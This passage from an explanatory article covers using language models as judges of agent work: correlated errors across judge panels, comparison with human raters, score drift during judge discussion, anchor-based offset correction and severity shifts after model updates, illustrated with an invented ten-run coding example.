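As the panel grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second rises towards ρ, so adding judges cannot bring the variance below ρ. With nine judges, the variance is 0.11 if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.39 = 0.46 if ρ is 0.39.

The table shows the square root of each variance, which is the typical error in points. The last column gives the number of independent judges that would have the same typical error as the correlated panel.

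| Judges | Typical error, ρ = 0 | Typical error, ρ = 0.39 | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.62 | 2.6 |

Averaging brings the score for the billing repair closer to the right one if one judge overlooks the failed test for 29 February and the others notice it, but not if they all overlook it. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant error. If nine judges each score half a point too high, their average is half a point too high.

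### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, as judges. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

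The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong on about 29 of 319 pairs.

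Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. The judges may share a reading that a large minority of people also hold. The task is also very different from rating agents, so the exact correlation may not apply there.

Other sets of judges give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Neither model family, prompt style nor training seed (the random starting point for training) fully explained the shared errors. Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one vote from the very small Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes 48.2%.

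In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of sentence ratings, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average size of the bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. Using more than three judges brought little further benefit.

These findings are compatible, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared panels with the average single judge, while Kohli compared them with the best one. Some judges in a panel score too high and others too low, so their biases partly cancel out. A panel of three is therefore a sensible choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best, though a team with enough trusted scores to find out may do as well with that judge alone.

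### Agreement with each other and with people

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether larger panels of judges get closer to human judgement. Five language models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The researchers averaged two people's scores, then measured how closely the models and the third person matched that average.

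The results are reported as angles, where a smaller angle means a closer match. The cosine of each angle is a correlation, so the table gives approximate correlations.

| Rater | Task quality | Natural language | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | .49 | .25 | .29 |
| Two judges | .57 | .32 | .36 |
| Five judges | .63 | .38 | .41 |
| Unlimited judges (projected) | .64 | .40 | .43 |
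| One person | .55 | .43 | .44 |

For task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can check, two judges together matched the human scores better than another person did. For the other two criteria, even an unlimited panel would match the human scores less closely than one person, although the gap for invented content is very small. This projection assumes that the gain from each extra judge keeps shrinking at a steady rate.

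Agreement among the judges did not reveal this. On natural language, two judges' ratings correlated at .36 on average, the same as two people's, but a judge's and a person's correlated at only .21. A team that measured agreement only among its judges could conclude that they were as good as human raters.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in June 2026, suggests that judges may also share a bias with the models they rate. Juan Manuel Contreras had 25 models describe themselves in a questionnaire. A panel of three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour, and 151 people rated 300 of those samples.

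One of the five traits was responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The judges' ratings correlated at .59 with people's. If a single real quality lay behind all three sets of scores, the models' descriptions should have correlated at about .32 or more with people's ratings. The judges may therefore have been responding to something that appears in models' self-descriptions but matters less to people.

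Simple self-preference can't explain the result, because no judge rated models from its own developer. The result also remained after controlling for length and formatting. But it appeared for only one of the five traits, and with 25 models the lower-than-expected .18 could be due to chance. If the bias is real, comparing the three judges with one another would not reveal it.

### When judges discuss their scores

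Discussion among judges could correct errors that averaging their scores can't. If one judge runs the billing code for 29 February and finds that it produces the wrong date, it could show the others the result, and they could all revise their scores. But discussion could also spread one judge's mistake.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, score 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5. In the main arrangement, one copy of a model acted as a strict judge and another as a lenient one. Each scored the essay, then read the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own, over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. Human raters gave the essays an average of 3.49.

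| Arrangement | Average score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.644 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.973 |
| Strict and lenient judges discuss | 2.90 | 0.935 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 |
| Two neutral judges discuss | 3.25 | 0.733 |

The lenient judge moved towards the strict one, so the discussion ended close to the strict judge's scores, not halfway between the two. Sharing only the reasons and not the scores made the error larger, so seeing the other judge's score wasn't the main problem. Pairing different models didn't solve it either. The best such pair had an error of 0.639 on the essays, while the better of its two models had an error of 0.528 alone.

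The instructions may explain much of the drift. The strict judge had to assume that the essay had flaws and ignore any strength it couldn't verify, while the lenient judge had to lower scores it had given without evidence. Scores could therefore fall more easily than they could rise. Two neutral judges did much better, but after discussion they were still less accurate than a single judge on the essays and no more accurate on a set of news summaries.

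Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied discussion between older models. A judge compared two chatbot answers, a critic challenged the verdict, and the judge could then revise it. Working alone, a judge based on Qwen 32B kept the same verdict 77.2% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. After one round with GPT-4o-mini as the critic, this fell to 62.1%, and two more rounds raised it only to 64.2%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, it fell only to 75.4%.

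Ma and colleagues interpret the drop as stronger bias. But they had encouraged the critic to disagree, and a judge that changes its mind more often will be less consistent even if it has no greater preference for the first answer. Judging without debate worked better. When several judges gave verdicts independently and another judge read them all before writing its own, bias was lower than with a single judge.

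Well-informed judges also lost some accuracy through discussion in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Each group had one person and two model judges. The researchers had steered one model towards sound beliefs and the other towards mistaken ones. The group heard a debate about a question and then deliberated.

| Model judge's starting beliefs | Correct before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
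|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 83.7% | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Mistaken | 22.1% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Hearing the debate helped the judges with sound beliefs, but they lost most of the gain after talking to the rest of the group. The judges with mistaken beliefs gained little, and the model judges' confidence stayed high throughout. The two model judges in a group agreed no more often after deliberating than before.

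A team that wants its judges to exchange information should therefore save their independent scores first. It could then pass on evidence that another judge can check, such as a line in the trajectory or a test's output, without the first judge's opinion of it. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on agents.

### Scoring again and scoring against anchors

Sunkavalli tested both repeated scoring and correction in the audit of 12 essay judges. Repeated scoring made the results stable but not accurate. Nine judges reached a dependability of .80, a common standard for consistency, after scoring each essay once, and the other three had to score each essay twice. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, accounted for 38% to 100% of the remaining variation, depending on the judge.

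To test accuracy, Sunkavalli compared the judges' errors on four sets of English essays with the typical difference between two trained human raters. Even with three scores averaged per essay, the best judge's error was smaller than the human difference on only one set. On another, its error was 3.54 points, compared with a difference of 1.88 between the human raters. Averaging repeated scores only gives a more precise estimate of the score the judge tends to give.

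Comparing a judge with human scores helps more. Sunkavalli used some of the Portuguese essays as anchors, calculated the difference between each judge's average score and the human average, and subtracted it from the judge's scores for 400 other essays. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100.

The next table compares methods that all used 100 anchors. The last two columns show wrong decisions as a share of all essays for Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, with a pass mark of 600.

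| Correction | Typical error, all judges | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Subtract the average offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Also adjust the spread | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Match scores rank by rank | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Subtracting the offset cut wrong decisions from 57% of essays to 26%, but increased the share of wrongful passes. Before the correction, Nova Lite failed nearly every essay, so it rarely passed a bad one. The correction raised all its scores, which lifted some bad essays above the pass mark along with good ones.

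Adjusting the spread may help a little more, but the difference is too small to be sure. The last method replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same rank, so the judge's middle score becomes the middle human score. It was less accurate because it fits the chance variation in a small anchor set too closely.

These tests were not part of Sunkavalli's original plan, and they use the questionable human scores from correction websites. The remaining error is still unsurprising, because an offset cannot remove a judge's disagreements about particular essays.

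### Correcting a judge with ten runs

Suppose engineers score ten of the coding agent's runs for correctness, and the company's judge scores the same runs. The scores below are invented. The company releases any repair that scores at least 4.

| Run | Engineers | Judge | Difference | Corrected judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 3.3 |
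| 5 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.3 |

The differences add up to 7 across the ten runs, so the judge scores 0.7 points too high on average. Subtracting 0.7 from every score gives the last column and reduces the typical error from 1.05 points to 0.78. That somewhat overstates the benefit, because the offset comes from the same ten runs.

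The correction then applies to new runs. If the judge gives the billing repair a 4, the corrected score is 3.3, close to the engineers' 3, and the company doesn't release the repair. But the judge still hasn't detected the fault, and a repair that deserved its 4 would also be corrected to 3.3.

Run 8 is such a case. Before the correction, the judge wrongly passed runs 4 and 5. Afterwards, it wrongly passed run 5 and wrongly failed run 8, so it still made two wrong decisions. For a judge that gives whole-number scores, subtracting 0.7 has the same effect on releases as raising the pass mark from 4 to 5.

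The judge's leniency also depends on the quality of the work. It scores the six runs that deserve 3 or less a full point too high on average, but the four better ones only 0.25 too high. Subtracting the same offset from every score would correct the weak runs too little and the strong ones too much. Sunkavalli found this kind of pattern on some sets of essays and the reverse on another, so a team has to check how leniency varies on its own task.

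Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the offset. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 1.3 points. With 100 runs and the same amount of variation, it would be about 0.5 to 0.9.

More anchors won't correct the score for run 5, where the judge gave full marks to a repair that deserved a 3. Catching a missed fault takes better evidence or a second judge that doesn't tend to miss the same faults. A team with a panel can correct each judge's offset and then average the scores, which deals with general severity and some of the disagreements about particular runs.

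The anchor runs need to resemble the work that the judge will score. An offset estimated under one rubric may be wrong under another. When Sunkavalli switched to a single overall score, some judges' severity shifted by more than half the standard deviation of human scores. The offset may also differ between agents, since judges can favour their own model's work and accept more failures from stronger agents. A team comparing two agents should therefore have anchor runs from both.

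### When the judge's model changes

An offset can also go out of date when the provider updates the judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays, and severity shifted in every pair by more than chance could explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
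| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so one update's effect doesn't predict the next one's. All the models ran on Amazon's platform, and changes in how Amazon ran them may have caused some of the shifts.

If a company switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 halfway through a year, its agents could appear to get much worse without having changed. Calculating a separate offset for each version from 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline from 133 points to about zero on average. In any single use, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points.

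Detecting a change in a judge takes fewer cases. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. The test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of tests. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift in Opus, took about 100 essays. Checking for a change in agreement with human scores worked less well. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it could not show whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

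The 20-essay check needs no human scores, because it compares the judge's new scores only with its earlier ones. A team can run it on 20 saved trajectories whenever the provider announces an update, and on a schedule in case the provider changes the model without notice. The team should keep the old scores, because the earlier version may no longer be available for comparison, as happened when Amazon withdrew Sonnet 4 during the audit. If the check finds a shift, the team needs the engineers' scores again to calculate a new offset.
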